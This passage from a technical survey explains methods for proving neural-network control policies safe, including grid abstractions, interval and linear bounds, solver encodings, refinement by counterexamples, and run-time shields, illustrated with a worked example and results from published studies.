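*Minimal Information Control Invariance via Vector Quantization* (Yuceel, Tchalakov and Mitra, 2026) trains a network to learn the regions together with the control signals. An encoder assigns each state to the nearest of a finite list of codes, and a decoder turns each code into a fixed sequence of inputs for the next sampling period. The encoder is an invertible affine map, so each region is a convex polytope that a program can check separately. For a quadrotor drone with 12 state variables, the learned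 controller needed 157 times fewer codes than a uniform grid. However, its safety certificate applies to a polynomial approximation of the drone's dynamics near hovering, not the full nonlinear equations.

Verification on a grid also gets harder as the control frequency rises. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues studied an airplane that uses a camera to steer along a runway. They used 16,384 cells but gave the network the exact state. At 1 Hz, they could verify that the airplane stays on the runway for 90 percent of starting cells. This fell to 76 percent at 10 Hz and to zero at 100 Hz, where the rounding to whole cells at each step is larger than the actual motion.

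Their solution is to treat the control as continuous and replace the network in each cell with a linear function plus an error interval. This raised the verified share to 84 percent, or 83 percent with error intervals 10 percent wider. They estimated the intervals from samples, so the result depends on whether the intervals contain the network's outputs. For about 80 percent of the cells, the verifiers α,β-CROWN and nnenum could neither confirm nor refute the intervals, even though α,β-CROWN had up to 12 hours per query.

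## Verifying a policy that reads the exact state

Without a quantizer before it, a network can produce infinitely many control inputs within one cell, so running it once at the center is no longer enough to find the cell's outgoing edges. A program can bound the network's outputs over the cell and pass that range to the plant, give a solver the network and the plant as one problem, or run the network at the center and add a margin. Each method can produce a sound graph, but some add many *false edges*, which match no real step of the system.

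### Separate bounds and the lost dependence

The simplest way to bound a network over a cell is interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, layer by layer. For the good policy (k = 1) on the cell from 0.5 to 1, the first unit receives x + 1 and outputs between 1.5 and 2. The second receives x − 1, which is never positive on this cell, and outputs 0. The control input therefore lies between −1 and −0.5. Passing that range to the plant gives the successor range found earlier, −0.2 to 1.1, although the real loop reaches only 0.3 to 0.6.

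The value 1.1 comes from combining the state x = 1 with the input −0.5, but the policy outputs −0.5 only at x = 0.5. Likewise, −0.2 comes from combining x = 0.5 with the input for x = 1. Once the program has reduced the policy to a range of inputs, it no longer tracks which input goes with which state, so it must allow every combination.

Separate bounds on the state and input overestimate the spread of successors most when the policy corrects strongly. On a cell of width h where the policy is −kx, they give a spread of (1.6 + k)h, while the real spread is |1.6 − k|h. With k = 1.6, the loop would send every state near zero to exactly zero, but separate bounds would give a spread of 3.2 times the cell's width. They add no error where the input is constant, as on the cell from 1 to 1.5, where the good policy always outputs −1.

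The false edges are harmless with the original safe set, but they would make the proof fail if the safe set were [−1, 1]. The false edge from the cell between 0.5 and 1 would lead outside the set, so the safety algorithm would remove that cell. It would then remove the cell from 0 to 0.5, whose separate bounds reach 0.8, and by symmetry no cell would remain. With the true successors, all four cells are safe. Halving the cell width would also make the proof succeed here, but it doubles the number of cells for each state variable.

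Interval arithmetic can lose the dependence between units inside the network too. On the wider interval from 0.5 to 1.5, it bounds the policy's two units separately and gives an output range of −1.5 to 0, although the true range is −1 to −0.5.

Sun and colleagues note that some earlier closed-loop methods estimated the network's outputs and the plant's reachable states separately. This allows a specialized tool for each part. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) enclose the outputs of the ACAS Xu networks by passing sets of inputs through the layers, and enclose the aircraft's motion with a validated simulator. Their analysis stops after 20 seconds but covers every instant until then, whereas Bak and Tran's backward search checks for collisions only once per second.

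*Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* shows that analyzing the network and the plant separately can fail where a joint analysis succeeds. It tested a simple method that first analyzed the network alone to find the range of observations in which the network could choose each action, then used those ranges as conditions on the plant. This method failed on every benchmark instance, either because the resulting sets touched unsafe states or because time ran out. A joint analysis proved most of the same controllers safe when their sensors were exact.

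### Asking a solver whether a step exists

A joint encoding keeps the state as one shared unknown. To decide whether the graph needs an edge from the cell between 0.5 and 1 to the cell between 1 and 1.5, the program asks a solver for numbers that satisfy all of these conditions:

- 0.5 ≤ x < 1 and 1 ≤ x⁺ < 1.5,
- x⁺ = 1.6x + u,
- u = 1 − h₁ + h₂, where h₁ = relu(x + 1) and h₂ = relu(x − 1).

Once the solver fixes which ReLU units are active, the *activation pattern*, all the conditions are linear. Two units have four patterns. The first unit cannot be inactive, because that would require x ≤ −1, and the second cannot be active, because that would require x ≥ 1. The remaining pattern gives u = −x, so x⁺ = 0.6x is below 0.6 and cannot reach 1. No solution exists, so the program can leave out the edge.

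If the solver runs out of time, the edge has to stay, since only a missing edge can make a proof wrong.

### A robot steered by laser distances

In a 2018 study, Sun and colleagues applied this idea to their laser-guided robot, which has linear dynamics and a ReLU controller and moves among polygonal obstacles in a flat workspace. Its LiDAR scanner uses laser beams to measure the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of several evenly spaced directions. The scanner must keep a fixed heading, as on a drone that moves without turning.

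The solver needs a formula for the scanner's measurement at each position. If a beam points to the right and hits a vertical wall 10 meters from the origin, the measured distance is 10 minus the robot's horizontal position. When the robot moves and the beam hits a different obstacle, the distance can jump. Sun and colleagues therefore divide the workspace into regions in which each beam always hits the same edge. Inside such an *imaging-adapted* region, every measurement is an affine function of position, meaning a linear function plus a constant.

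To find the regions, their program draws a line from each corner of an obstacle or of the workspace, opposite to each beam direction, until the line meets an obstacle. These lines mark the positions where a beam passes from one edge to another. With 12 corners, 8 beams produced 137 regions, and 298 beams produced 142,487 regions in 87 seconds. The program then divides the remaining state variables, such as velocity, into grid cells.

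To decide which edges to remove, the solver takes each pair of cells and searches for a position, a scanner image and an activation pattern that would move the robot from one to the other. It alternates between two kinds of reasoning:

1. A Boolean solver proposes an activation pattern without looking at the weights or the dynamics.
2. A convex optimization program checks whether any state and input fit that pattern.
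3. If none do, the program extracts a small set of conflicting conditions, and the Boolean solver avoids every pattern that contains the same conflict.

In the running example, the conflict between x < 1 and an active second unit rules out two of the four patterns. Sun and colleagues collect such conflicts for each region before testing any edges. For one network with 32 neurons, only 11 of about 4.3 billion activation patterns were possible in the region they examined, and finding them took 2.8 seconds. Testing an edge for a network with 102 neurons in one hidden layer then took about 7 seconds, while the solver had not finished after an hour without the precomputed conflicts.

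The depth of the network was a greater obstacle than its size. Preparing one region took 53 seconds for a network with 62 neurons in two hidden layers, but three and a half hours for a network with the same number of neurons in three hidden layers.

After removing the impossible edges, the algorithm works backward from the cells that touch an obstacle or the workspace boundary to compute the safety fixed point. The cells that remain are safe for all time, though they may not cover the entire true safe set.

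The experiments give running times for the separate stages but no finished safe set. Computing one would be hard because each ordered pair of regions is a possible edge, and the 142,487 regions form about 20 billion pairs even before the program divides the velocities. At 0.1 seconds per test, roughly the fastest time reported, checking them all would take more than 60 years on one processor. To reduce the number of tests, the algorithm groups neighboring regions and tries to rule out edges to a whole group at once.

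### What network verifiers can do now

Those running times are from 2018. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, show how a current verifier handles the whole closed-loop map x⁺ = f(x, π(x)) as one computation. For a given cell, α,β-CROWN computes two linear functions of the state x that bound the successors from below and above. Because these bounds are functions of x, they keep much of the dependence on x that plain ranges lose.

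The interval from 0.5 to 1.5 in the running example shows the effect. There the good policy equals −x + relu(x − 1). The ReLU term has a bend at x = 1, but it always lies between 0 and 0.5x − 0.25. Adding −x and the plant's 1.6x gives

0.6x ≤ x⁺ ≤ 1.1x − 0.25.

The minimum of the lower bound is 0.3 and the maximum of the upper bound is 1.4, which together give the true range. Plain interval arithmetic gives −0.7 to 2.4. Even with the network's exact output range, separate bounds would give −0.2 to 1.9.

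Linear bounds are not always this tight. When they are too loose to give an answer, the verifier splits the cell into smaller boxes and bounds each one again. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these boxes at once. Building the graph also takes less work with this method, because one enclosing box gives all the edges out of a cell, whereas Sun and colleagues need separate tests for possible destinations.

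Such verifiers still have a weakness: they are built around a fixed list of simple operations and have no tight linear bounds for nonlinear functions of several variables, which are common in plant equations. Akinwande and colleagues address this with a tool that encloses these functions between piecewise linear surfaces and inserts them into the same computation as the network. When the bounds are too loose, the tool can divide the range of a state variable or fix whether a neuron is active. They found that this scales better than encoding everything as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimization problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Their analysis covers a finite horizon, but a finite abstraction needs bounds for only one step from each cell.

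Large networks with image inputs can still defeat current verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, as the camera-steered airplane of ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues showed.

### The center plus a margin

A cheaper method runs the network once, at the center c of the cell, and bounds how far other states in the cell can end up from the center's successor. If the cell has radius r, the plant multiplies state differences by at most a and input differences by at most b, and the policy has Lipschitz constant L, the margin is

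a·r + b·L·r.

For the good policy on the cell from 0.5 to 1, the center 0.75 moves to 0.45. With r = 0.25, a = 1.6 and b = L = 1, the margin is 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65, so the successors lie between −0.2 and 1.1. Separate bounds give the same interval because both methods add the two effects as if they pushed in the same direction. The Lipschitz constant of the whole loop on this cell is 0.6, which gives a margin of 0.15 and the exact interval from 0.3 to 0.6.

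Using one Lipschitz constant for the whole network can give looser bounds than using output ranges. On the cell from 1 to 1.5, the good policy is constant, but L = 1 still adds 0.25 to the margin. The computed successors then reach 1.65 instead of 1.4, so the safety algorithm removes this cell. It then removes the two cells below, which leaves the winning set empty. Computing a separate Lipschitz constant for each cell avoids this, because the constant is 0 where the policy is constant.

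Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, reverse the calculation because available bounds on a network's variation are often too loose. They first find the largest tolerance μ such that the graph is safe if the control input anywhere in a cell differs from the control input at the cell's center by at most μ. A network verifier then checks, cell by cell, whether the network stays within that tolerance. Standard verifiers can do this because the check involves only the network's inputs and outputs.

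In the running example, this works only if the tolerance can differ between cells. The table below covers the positive half of the winning set [−1.5, 1.5]. The second column gives the tolerance that keeps all successors inside that set, and the third gives the good policy's largest actual deviation from its output at the cell's center.

| Cell | Tolerance | Real deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
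| 0.5 to 1 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.10 | 0 |

The network passes in every cell. However, the algorithm of Santa Cruz and Shoukry uses the same tolerance μ for all cells. In this example μ would have to be 0.1, and the network would fail in the first two cells even though the loop is safe. Their general framework allows a different tolerance in each cell.

### Landing an aircraft by camera

Santa Cruz and Shoukry tested their method on an aircraft approaching a runway. A network with two layers of 128 neurons controls the aircraft's pitch from a 16 × 16 pixel black-and-white camera image. The speed is constant and the aircraft always points toward the runway.

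To connect the image to the state, they rewrite the camera as another ReLU network with weights set by hand. They describe the aircraft's state by where the ends of a runway edge appear in the image. A pixel is lit if the line between those ends crosses one of the pixel's four sides, which a program can test by comparing the signs of a few linear expressions. The construction uses 68 neurons per pixel, or 17,408 for each runway edge. Joining this network to the controller gives a single network that maps the state to the control input.

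The camera network cannot match the camera exactly, although Santa Cruz and Shoukry state that it does. A ReLU network's output changes continuously with its input, while a black-and-white pixel jumps from 0 to 1. The result therefore applies to the camera network, not to a camera with binary pixels. The model also leaves out image noise.

The grid has 16³ = 4,096 cells. Building and checking the graph took between 2,000 and 7,000 seconds for each of seven tolerances, and the final tolerance was 1.1. The network check then took 76 seconds per cell on average. At that rate, the whole grid would take about 86 hours. The reported timings cover cells 1 to 500 and a separate sample of 100 random cells. The graph check covered only 20 steps, or two seconds of flight at the sampling time of 0.1 seconds. Computing a backward fixed point on the same graph could have covered an unlimited time horizon.

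### Template polyhedra for unbounded time

*Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Bacci, 2021) describes a method that creates the cells as it explores the loop, instead of using a fixed grid, and gives them shapes suited to the plant. The user supplies a *template*, a list of directions in the state space. For each direction, the program computes how far the successors can extend, and these limits form a polyhedron around the successors. With two state variables x and v, the directions ±x and ±v produce rectangles, and adding the four diagonal directions produces octagons.

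The method analyzes the network and plant together. For each polyhedron, action and direction, it solves an MILP that maximizes the successor state's position in that direction, subject to the network selecting that action. The search proves safety for all time once every new polyhedron lies inside those already found and no polyhedron contains an unsafe state, but it may never stop.

Cruise control shows why the template matters. The following car must not hit a leading car that travels at a constant 28 meters per second. Suppose the leading car is between 100 and 130 meters along the road, and the following car is between 80 and 110. A rectangle stores only these ranges, so even if the real gap is always 20 meters, the rectangle includes a collision, with the leading car at 100 and the following car at 110. This is the lost dependence again, now between two state variables. Octagons can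 store the gap, but they also store the absolute positions, which keep increasing, so new octagons never fit inside old ones. Bacci's custom template keeps the gap and the difference in speed and drops the positions.

The same idea works for the cart-pole benchmark, in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole. The template tracks the pole's angle and angular velocity but not the cart's position, so the proof does not bound how far the cart travels.

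The tested networks have two hidden layers, with 32 neurons per layer for the bouncing ball and 64 for the other tasks. Each network chooses between two actions. The time limit was 300 seconds per network, and the averages cover only successful proofs.

| Benchmark | Template | Proved safe | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | rectangles | 11 of 11 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | octagons | 11 of 11 | 47 s |
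| Cruise control, exact sensors | custom | 20 of 22 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, sensor errors up to 0.05 | custom | 5 of 22 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.001 s | custom | 4 of 6 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.02 s | custom | 3 of 6 | 174 s |

Bacci takes the drop from 20 to 5 to mean that few of the cruise controllers remain safe when the sensors are slightly wrong. The experiment does not establish this, because the method cannot prove a controller unsafe. Some of the other 17 may be safe but need a better template or more time to verify.

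The cruise-control results also need checking against the code. According to the published setup, the following car starts at 36 meters per second, as little as 30 meters behind the leader, and can brake at no more than 1 meter per second squared. Even at full braking, it would gain at least 32 meters on the leader before matching its speed, so no controller could prevent a collision from the closest starting positions. Either the experiments used different values or the 20 proofs are wrong.

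## Telling an unsafe policy from a grid that is too coarse

A failed check, like those of Bacci's 17 unproved cruise controllers, can have three causes. The policy may be unsafe from a starting state where a better policy would be safe. No policy may exist that is safe from that state. Or the loop may be safe, but the abstraction is too coarse to prove it.

A graph of the closed loop alone cannot distinguish an unsafe policy from a grid that is too coarse. It contains only the edges for the inputs the policy chooses, and the backward search of Sun and colleagues marks a cell as unsafe if any path leads from it to an unsafe cell. Under the bad policy (k = 0.5), the state of the running example grows by a factor of 1.1 per step. Each positive cell therefore has an edge to the next one out, the outermost cell has an edge to the outside, and by symmetry the search marks all eight cells. The policy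 is at fault here, but the search also marked every cell under the good policy, which is safe, when a crude Lipschitz margin enlarged its successors. The winning set and the certified actions show what other inputs would have done in each cell, which the closed-loop graph does not.

### The inclusion test

Let W be the winning set, and let C(q) be the certified actions of a cell q, which can now be any inputs in the actuator's range, not only those on a list. The policy π passes the *inclusion test* if π(x) ∈ C(q) for every cell q in W and every state x in q. If π passes, every trajectory that starts in W stays there forever under π.

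The proof uses the safety argument for feedback refinement, with π(x(t)) as the input chosen from C(q). That argument holds for any choice from C(q), so the choice may depend on the exact state. Each step leads to another state in W, where the policy's input is certified again, so the loop is safe at every sample.

This test depends on the plant only through C(q), which a program computes once. Testing a new network then requires only a bound on its outputs in each cell. In the running example, allowing all inputs between −1 and 1 leaves W at [−1.5, 1.5]. The table compares the certified ranges on the positive cells with the outputs of the bad policy.

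| Cell | Certified inputs | Outputs, k = 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | −1 to 0.7 | −0.25 to 0 | certified |
| 0.5 to 1 | −1 to −0.1 | −0.5 to −0.25 | certified |
| 1 to 1.5 | −1 to −0.9 | −0.75 to −0.5 | not certified |
| 1.5 to 2 | none | −1 to −0.75 | outside W |

Within W, the policy's actions fall outside the certified ranges only in the cell from 1 to 1.5 and its mirror image, so a repair only has to change the policy in those two cells. Its certified actions closer to zero don't make it safe, because the state grows until it reaches a faulty cell. A run from x = 1 leaves the safe set on the eighth step, which confirms that the failure is real. Since 1 lies in W, another policy could have prevented this.

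### A partial converse

A policy can be safe even if some of its actions are uncertified. With k = 0.7, the policy outputs −0.7 at x = 1, which is outside the certified range. Yet the closed loop maps the cell from 1 to 1.5 into the interval from 0.9 to 1.4, and the state never leaves [−1.5, 1.5]. The input −0.7 would be unsafe at x = 1.49, but the policy doesn't use it there. The inclusion test still fails because it requires each input to be safe throughout the cell.

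A converse holds for policies that are constant on each cell. Let u_q be the policy's input in cell q, and suppose that verification finds an invariant set S, meaning a set of safe cells such that, for each q in S, u_q is available and F₂(q, u_q) ⊆ S. Then S lies inside W, and u_q is certified for every q in S.

The proof uses the fact that W is the largest set of safe cells in which every cell has an input leading only to cells in the set. S has this property, with u_q as the input, so S ⊆ W. Therefore F₂(q, u_q) ⊆ S ⊆ W, which is the definition of u_q ∈ C(q).

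If such a policy uses an uncertified action in some cell, no invariant set on this abstraction can include that cell. The real loop may still be safe, and a finer grid may make it possible to prove this.

### Doomed states and states lost to the grid

The outermost cell, from 1.5 to 2, is outside W because it contains states above 5/3, which cannot be kept safe. The cell's other states can be kept safe, and are excluded only because they share a cell with those states. A cell's absence from W therefore shows only that the abstraction was not enough to prove the cell safe.

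To prove that a state is doomed, a program must never overestimate the set of doomed states, so it can include only those from which every input leads to a violation. Kresse and colleagues maintain such a *certified losing set*, which is always a subset of the true one. In the example, three rounds of the iteration toward 5/3 prove that all states above 1.748 are doomed, but leave those between 1.5 and 1.748 undecided. Kresse and colleagues' procedure returns "unknown", not "unsafe", when it cannot find a safe alternative even at the first step.

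In a finite system with exactly known transitions, every state can be classified as safe or unsafe. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) calls a state safe if some policy avoids failure from it under every possible outcome. A *fault* is a safe state paired with a policy's action there that can lead to an unsafe state. Every run that starts in a safe state and ends in failure contains a fault, because it must move from a safe state to an unsafe one at some point.

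A fault can be found without computing the whole winning set. The testing method that Schmalz and Jain build on first finds runs of the policy that fail, then decides whether the states along them are safe. Propagating unsafety backward from the failures takes time linear in the size of the graph, but Schmalz and Jain found it unusable in practice because there were too many unsafe states. Their algorithm, iPI, starts from a given policy and changes it only as it discovers unsafe states. It performed about as well as the best earlier algorithm on that algorithm's benchmarks, and scaled exponentially better on a version of the game Flappy Bird.

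In the bad policy's run from x = 1, the exact fault is at x = 1.61, because the next state, 1.77, is beyond 5/3. On the grid, the policy's action is already uncertified at x = 1, five steps earlier, so checking against the certified actions gives a conservative location for the fault.

### False counterexamples

A path in the loop's graph to an unsafe cell may be a *false counterexample*, one that no real trajectory follows. This happens because a real trajectory may enter a cell in one place while the next edge starts from another. *Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* (CEGAR) uses such paths to decide where the abstraction needs more detail:

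1. Search the graph for a path from a starting cell to an unsafe cell. If there is none, the policy is safe.
2. Replay the path on the real system, keeping only the real states that follow it from cell to cell.
3. If some state follows the path to its end, the failure is real.
4. Otherwise, split the cell where the replay breaks, so that the states that the replay reached are separated from those that can take the next edge. Then start again.

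Suppose the system starts between 1.5 and 1.6 under the good policy (k = 1). The graph has an edge from the outermost cell to the outside, but only states above 1.875 can take it. In the replay, the starting states move to between 1.4 and 1.56 instead of leaving, so the path is false.

Splitting the cell at 1.75 removes this path but leaves a longer one, because the cell from 1.5 to 1.75 has successors up to 1.8. The replay fails again, and the program splits that cell at 1.625. The cell from 1.5 to 1.625 now leads only to states between 1.4 and 1.6, and the proof succeeds with the rest of the grid unchanged.

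A successful replay rules out a false alarm, but it doesn't show that the policy caused the failure. For example, the good policy's run from 1.7 really fails, but it does so because 1.7 is a doomed state. Telling the three causes apart therefore requires both a replay and information about which states can be saved.

### Predicate abstraction of neural policies

Researchers at Saarland University have developed this kind of refinement for neural policies that choose among a finite list of actions. The policies act in planning problems with bounded integer variables, which have finitely many states, though often too many to enumerate. The researchers divide the states using *predicates*, which are linear conditions such as x ≤ y, instead of a grid. States that satisfy the same predicates share an abstract state.

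Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, defined a *policy predicate abstraction*, which contains only transitions that the policy takes. For each possible transition between two abstract states, a solver searches for a state in the first where the network selects the transition's action and that action leads to the second. Encoding the whole network for a general-purpose solver was too slow, so they let the integer variables take real values, which allowed Marabou, a solver built for ReLU networks, to handle the query. If the query has no solution over the reals, it has none over the integers. If Marabou finds a fractional solution, the program splits the range of a fractional variable and tries again.

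The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and the researchers chose the predicates by hand. On tasks that involve restacking blocks, the method proved the policies safe from every start state once the predicates captured everything except the cost of moves. On a car-racing task, it proved nothing until the predicates distinguished every state. Abstractions of intermediate coarseness gave the best results. Coarser ones made each solver query slow, because the network's input region was large, and finer ones produced too many abstract states.

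Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, use CEGAR to choose predicates automatically. They distinguish two kinds of false counterexample. In the first, the system has no real path that follows the counterexample's actions. In the second, such a path exists, but the network selects a different action somewhere along it.

The program first checks whether the path exists when the network is ignored, which takes little compute. If it does, the program runs the network on each state of that path. At the first state where the network's choice differs from the one the path requires, the program adds predicates that separate this state from a *witness*, another state in the same abstract state where the network makes the required choice. It also traces these predicates back to the start of the path. Checking the path one state at a time avoids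 a solver query that contains a copy of the network for every step.

They tested 27 policies with a limit of 12 hours each. The table gives the results of this witness-based method.

| Task | Proved safe | Shown unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 blocks | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 blocks | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Sliding-tile puzzle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Transport | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The safety proofs took between 9 seconds and almost 12 hours. The general model checker nuXmv proved none of the policies safe, although it was sometimes faster at finding unsafe paths. The method usually reached its limit at around 80 predicates. In most tasks, most refinements dealt with the system's transitions, but in one transport task the network's choices caused 20 of the 22 refinements.

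A witness may differ from the problematic state in many variables that don't affect the network's decision. In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023) used a solver to identify the variables that do affect it, and split only on those. This sometimes helped, but no variant was consistently best. In *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024) extended the abstraction to policies that choose only among the currently applicable actions.

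The newest version, *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026), handles random outcomes and bounds the probability that a policy reaches an unsafe state. A counterexample is now a set of paths whose total probability exceeds the allowed limit. It can be false even if every path in it is real, because the paths may begin in different start states, and then their probabilities cannot be added. The program completed its analysis on 16 of 32 instances. For one block-stacking policy, it placed the worst-case probability of failure between 0.17 and 0.19.

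### When refinement does not end

All these CEGAR procedures terminate because the state space is finite. Each refinement separates at least two states that shared an abstract state, which can happen only finitely many times. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann leave continuous state variables to future work.

With continuous states, refinement can go on forever even if the policy is safe. Suppose the good policy starts anywhere between 1.5 and 5/3, where the loop is always safe. Repeated halving never puts a cell boundary at exactly 5/3, so the cell containing 5/3 always includes doomed states as well. The graph therefore always has a path from a starting cell to the outside, and the replay always shows that this path is false.

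A poor choice of split can cause the same problem even when there is a safety margin. For starting states between 1.5 and 1.6, two halvings were enough. If the program instead splits exactly where the false edge begins, the splits fall at 1.875, 1.797, 1.748, and so on toward 5/3. Each split removes one false path but leaves another that is one step longer, so the proof never succeeds.

No splitting rule can avoid this for all systems. Kresse and colleagues point out that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switching. Bak and Tran's refinement of the collision-avoidance system is guaranteed to end, but only because they accept a safety proof for the quantized system in place of one for the original.

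Even refinement that would eventually succeed can take too much computation. According to Abate, current algorithms either take a long time to find a small abstraction or quickly produce a large one. It therefore helps to know where more detail is needed. In *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022) study plants that are themselves modeled by neural networks, and compute lower and upper bounds on the probability that a control strategy succeeds from each cell. A low upper bound shows that the strategy performs poorly from that cell, while a wide gap between the bounds means that the abstraction is too imprecise to tell.

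## Shields: overriding the policy at run time

A *shield* is a component between the policy and the plant that checks every control input before the plant receives it. It lets certified actions through and replaces all others. The safety proof does not depend on what the network computes, so the loop can be proved safe even if the network is too large for any verifier or is known to be unsafe.

### Definition and proof

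Let W be the winning set, C(q) the certified actions of cell q, and Q the quantizer. When the policy proposes an input u in state x, the shield applies

S(x, u) = u if u ∈ C(Q(x)), and otherwise some input from C(Q(x)).

A natural replacement for the proposed input u is the certified input closest to it. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) uses this rule, called boundary projection, because it changes u as little as possible.

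If the first state lies in W, the shielded loop stays in W forever, whatever the policy proposes. Every cell q in W has at least one certified action, so the shield always has an input from C(q) to apply. The safety argument for feedback refinement holds for every choice from C(q), so the plant is safe at every sample. The proof uses the policy only as the source of u, so it also covers a network that has memory, acts at random or keeps learning while it runs. Outside W there are no certified actions, so the proof doesn't cover a start there, and the engineer has to decide separately what the controller should do.

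In the running example, the bad policy (k = 0.5) uses uncertified inputs in only two cells of W. In the cell from 1 to 1.5, the certified inputs run from −1 to −0.9, and the shield replaces the policy's output with −0.9. In the mirror-image cell, from −1.5 to −1, the shield replaces it with 0.9.

| Step | State without shield | State with shield | Policy's output | Input applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
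| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.500 | −0.900 |
| 1 | 1.100 | 0.700 | −0.350 | −0.350 |
| 2 | 1.210 | 0.770 | −0.385 | −0.385 |
| 3 | 1.331 | 0.847 | −0.424 | −0.424 |
| 4 | 1.464 | 0.932 | −0.466 | −0.466 |
| 5 | 1.611 | 1.025 | −0.512 | −0.900 |
| 6 | 1.772 | 0.740 | −0.370 | −0.370 |
| 7 | 1.949 | 0.814 | −0.407 | −0.407 |
| 8 | 2.144 (out) | 0.895 | −0.448 | −0.448 |

The policy's last two columns refer to the shielded run. The shielded loop is safe, but it still controls the plant poorly. The state repeatedly drifts outward until it passes 1 and the shield pushes it back, which happens every third to fifth step. The good policy (k = 1) would have brought the state to zero without the shield ever changing its output. Because a shield can hide a bad policy from anyone who looks only at the safety record, the frequency of the shield's interventions is worth logging.

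### Real-valued outputs and a finite list of inputs

The certified ranges in the running example come from an exact calculation. A tool such as SCOTS certifies only the inputs on a finite list, but a network can output any real number.

One solution is to round the network's output to the nearest input on the list and let the shield check the rounded value. The plant must then receive the rounded value too. Suppose the list is {−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1} and the network outputs 0.74 at x = 0.49. This rounds to 0.5, which is certified in that cell. Sending the plant 0.74 instead would take the state to 1.524, outside the winning set.

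Rounding also reduces precision. Near zero, the good policy's small corrections all round to 0, so the state grows until it passes 0.25 and triggers the first correction of −0.5. A finer list reduces this effect but makes the graph larger.

An output that lies between two certified inputs can be unsafe. For example, a car in front of an obstacle may be able to pass safely on the left or the right but not to drive straight on. Accepting every such output works in the running example because the winning set is a single interval and the input shifts the successors evenly.

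The alternative is to divide the inputs into ranges and draw edges for each range, covering the successors of every input in it. If a range is certified, the shield can let any output within it through unchanged. But the ranges have to be narrow. With four ranges of width 0.5, inputs between −1 and −0.5 can take a state in the cell [1, 1.5] as far as 1.9, so the safety algorithm removes that cell. It then removes all the others, and the winning set is empty. Twenty ranges of width 0.1 recover the exact certified ranges.

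The two methods also work together. The tool first computes the winning set from the listed inputs, which guarantees a replacement in every cell. It then uses ranges only to decide which outputs may pass unchanged. Even the four wide ranges are useful for this. In the cell from 0.5 to 1, they let through every output from −1 to −0.5.

### Unnecessary interventions

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, define a shield as minimally interfering if it blocks an action only when allowing it would make it impossible to guarantee safety. A shield that allows exactly the certified actions meets this definition on the graph, because any other input would let the opponent move to a cell outside W and eventually force a violation from there.

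On the real plant, the same shield may override the policy unnecessarily. The policy with k = 0.7 is safe on the whole winning set, but the shield overrides it for every state from 1 to about 1.29 because the policy's outputs there would be unsafe at other states in the same cell. With cells half as wide, the shield overrides it only between 1.25 and about 1.29.

Coarser grids make the problem much worse. If the cells have width 1, the winning set shrinks to [−1, 1], and the certified inputs in the cell from 0 to 1 run only from −1 to −0.6. The shield now overrides even the good policy at every state within 0.6 of zero. At x = 0.1, for instance, it replaces −0.1 with −0.6, which moves the state to −0.44. The shield therefore prevents a good controller from settling the state at zero.

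### From finite games to hybrid systems

Bloem and colleagues introduced shields in 2015 for systems with finitely many states. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied them to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). They derive the shield from a safety game built from two finite automata, one for the specification and one for what the environment can do.

One example is a hot water tank that holds 100 liters. Water flows out at up to 1 liter per second and flows in at 1 to 2 liters per second while a valve is open. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. An agent should learn to save energy without knowing in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

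The game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve above 93 liters, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 liters, bringing a tank at 94 to 100. The game does not include the heater. The computation needed for a shield depends only on the parts of the system that matter for safety, which is an advantage over verifying the complete policy.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes minimally, under a definition that accounts for the coarse model. The shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far, a later violation would be possible after that action whatever the agent did next. If the real environment does something the model excludes, the game counts as won and the shield permits every action from then on.

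A shield that looks only at the current state cannot enforce some kinds of limits. An acceleration limit, for example, involves three consecutive positions. Cano and colleagues show that a shield has to store the last two positions to limit acceleration and the last three to limit jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. They prove that less memory is not enough in general. To keep the computation manageable, their algorithm first solves the game for the speed limit and discards the losing states before adding the acceleration limit.

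### Edges estimated from samples

In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) computed shields on grids for plants that combine continuous motion with sudden jumps. In one example, a player must keep a ball bouncing with as few hits as possible. The player decides every 0.1 seconds whether to hit the ball, a hit works only when the ball is at least 4 meters high, and each bounce removes a random share of the ball's speed.

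Rigorous successor sets take a lot of computation for such systems, so they estimated the edges by simulation. From each cell they took n evenly spaced starting points per state variable, simulated one control period for each action, and drew an edge to every cell where a simulation ended. They treated randomness as another variable to sample, or used the worst case where they knew it.

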